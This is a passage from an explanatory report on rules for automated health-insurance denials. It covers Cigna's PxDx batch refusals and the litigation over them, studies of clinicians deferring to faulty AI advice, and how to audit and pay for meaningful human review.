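These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, including emergency triage. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as many medical devices.

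### What each rule would stop

Some rules forbid refusing care for particular reasons, while others require someone to assess the individual patient or take responsibility for the decision.

| Rule | Reasons it forbids | Must someone assess the individual? | Who may refuse care? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rule | Coverage criteria outside Medicare's rules | Yes | A suitable professional must review a medical refusal | Yes |
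| Federal rule on decision tools | Unlawful discrimination, including by age | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| California SB 1120 | Unlawful discrimination | Yes | Only a licensed professional, on medical grounds | Yes |
| EU AI Act, emergency triage | No specific medical reason | Not specified | Software may recommend, with trained human oversight | No |

A rule that forbids denying care for a particular reason can block software with a bad objective, as the Medicare Advantage rule would block the life-year score. But such a rule is hard to enforce if the insurer denies care for a forbidden reason and cites a permitted one. To detect this, an auditor would need to know how the software reached its recommendation.

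An individual assessment can also catch mistakes that a software block misses. The earlier rule on survival gains did not protect the 45-year-old whose gain someone had entered as 0.02 instead of 0.20. A doctor who read her file might know that the treatment works much better than that.

A qualified person's signature on the refusal is the easiest thing to check, because an auditor needs only a name and a licence number. But it doesn't show whether the signer read anything, and the inspector general's nursing-facility figures suggest how little it can guarantee. Insurers later reversed 95% of the June 2024 refusals they reconsidered on appeal, although the Medicare Advantage rule already required professional review by then. Even allowing for new documents and selective appeals, many refusals that should have had a professional review were overturned.

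### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Cigna, a large US health insurer, used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It checked each test or procedure against the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. Claims that did not match went into a batch that a Cigna doctor could refuse all at once. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors did this without opening the patients' files.

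Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment in this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that ProPublica based these figures on documents it had seen. A doctor who spent one minute on a batch of 50 claims would have the same average, so the figure doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each claim for 1.2 seconds. At that average, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time.

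Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to refuse thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review", and that Cigna's policies promised a decision by a medical director. As in the UnitedHealth case, the question is partly whether the company gave members the human decision it had promised.

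Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its formal answer to the complaint (Cigna, 2025), the company denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Cigna has also said publicly that the system checks claims for common, fairly cheap services after patients have received them, and that refusing a claim therefore doesn't deny anyone care.

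Unlike a denial based on nH Predict, Cigna's refusal to pay for a blood test doesn't force anyone to leave a nursing facility, but the patient may get the bill. Reading her file would have helped only if it contained something the codes leave out, such as a second diagnosis that justifies the test. If files almost never contain such information, a doctor who reads every one will reach the same result more slowly. The refusal rate doesn't show how often files contain it, but checking a random sample of complete files could.

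The plaintiffs filed their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in June, and Cigna responded with a *Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support* (2024). In March 2025 the court dismissed every plaintiff's claim for benefits, along with other claims by three of the six, and let the rest continue. By August 2026, the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) on the case's schedule named only two plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. On 30 October they asked the court to let the case proceed for a class of 3 million members, Hoff (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360. They argue that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case. Written arguments were already due to run into 2027, and the court has not found that Cigna broke the law.

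A law that required only a doctor's signature would not have changed how Cigna used PxDx, because doctors did sign the refusals. SB 1120 requires the professional to consider the patient's history and circumstances, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds.

### Whether clinicians correct faulty advice

Even a clinician with enough time may accept a bad recommendation. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US hospital clinicians to judge from written cases whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over because of their age.

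Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Ordinary AI predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and biased ones lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. When clinicians also saw an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, the biased predictions still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. Clinicians therefore can't be relied on to notice an age bias just because the software displays its reasons.

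Training may not be enough either. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the rest. With so few doctors, the size of the effect is uncertain.

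Both experiments tested diagnosis rather than coverage decisions, and they used written cases, so mistakes could not harm patients. An insurer's reviewer might defer more, because she never meets the patient, or less, if checking for errors is her main task. The best evidence from real decisions in this area is consistent with the experiments. The doctors who chose patients for the care-management programme corrected little of the racial gap in its scores.

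Yet clinicians override many prescribing alerts, so they don't always defer to software. Timing may be part of the reason. An alert interrupts a doctor who has already chosen a drug, whereas a reviewer often sees a recommendation before forming an opinion. If so, an insurer could reduce undue deference by having reviewers record their own decisions before they see the software's recommendation.

### What makes review more than a signature

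A reviewer needs enough time to read the relevant parts of the record, and that time varies by case. A legal minimum of five minutes, for example, would be too long for a duplicate bill and too short for a stroke patient with a long history. An insurer can still record how long reviewers keep each file open. An average of a few seconds is good evidence that nobody reviewed the files, although a long average doesn't prove that anybody did.

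The reviewer also needs the record itself and the software's inputs. If she sees only that the 45-year-old scored −$250,000, she might reasonably conclude that the treatment is a very poor use of money. With the inputs, she could see at once that someone had typed the price as $400,000 instead of $40,000. SB 1120 requires a refusal sent to the treating doctor to include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so the doctor can call and ask what that person read.

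A reviewer also cannot exercise much judgment if disagreeing with the software brings her penalties or extra work. The alleged targets at naviHealth are an extreme example. An employer can influence reviewers more mildly by letting them deny care with one click but requiring a written explanation for every approval. Reviewers with a daily quota would soon learn that denials help them finish on time.

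Insurers and regulators can audit how often reviewers agree with the software, but they can easily misread the result. In the invented example below, software recommends 1,000 refusals, and 100 of them are wrong. Only the reviewer who overturns refusals at random overturns any correct ones.

| Reviewer (invented example) | Refusals overturned | Agreement with software | Wrong refusals that remain |
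|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Catches half the errors | 50 | 95% | 50 |
| Catches nine in ten errors | 90 | 91% | 10 |
| Overturns one in ten at random | 100 | 90% | 90 |

The last two reviewers have almost the same agreement rate, but one leaves nine times as many wrong refusals uncorrected. A high agreement rate can also be harmless. If the software made only one mistake in 1,000 refusals, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 99.9% of the time.

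An auditor therefore needs to know which refusals were wrong. To find out, the auditor can have independent doctors decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's recommendation or the reviewer's decision. CMS's physician audits of refused requests come close to this. The auditor can also plant test files in the queue, each recommending refusal for a patient who clearly qualifies. A reviewer who catches half of all errors would sign 20 such refusals in a row only about once in a million times, so anyone who signs that many is almost certainly not reading them properly. The test files have to look ordinary, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

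### What more review costs

Better review costs money because it takes more time. If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 refusals, they would have needed 25,000 hours instead of 100, enough to occupy more than 70 doctors full time for two months. At an assumed $180 an hour, the reviews would have cost $4.5 million, or $15 a claim. Members would probably pay for much of this through higher premiums, and the doctors could not treat patients during those hours.

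Reviewing a claim for a cheap test could cost the insurer more than paying it. The insurer would then save money by approving the claim without review, even if it didn't meet the rules. The review requirement would make each refusal more expensive, like the penalty on denials in the life-year example. That helps patients whose claims the software wrongly rejected, but the insurer also pays for some unnecessary tests. For small bills, a quick refusal with a simple correction process may be better, provided that patients know how to use the process and don't have to pay in the meantime.

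Review can also delay care. Some patients in Medicare's WISeR pilot have waited weeks. If an insurer doubled the time spent on each case without hiring more reviewers, its queue would grow, and patients with sound requests would wait longer too. Software can reduce the delay by approving clear cases immediately and leaving only the doubtful ones to clinicians.

The cost of review is much easier to justify when an insurer is about to end coverage of a nursing-facility stay. At the same $180 an hour, a careful fifteen-minute review costs $45. Gene Lokken's family paid at least $12,000 a month, or about $400 a day, after UnitedHealth stopped paying. The review therefore costs about a ninth of what a family like his would pay for one day of wrongly refused coverage.
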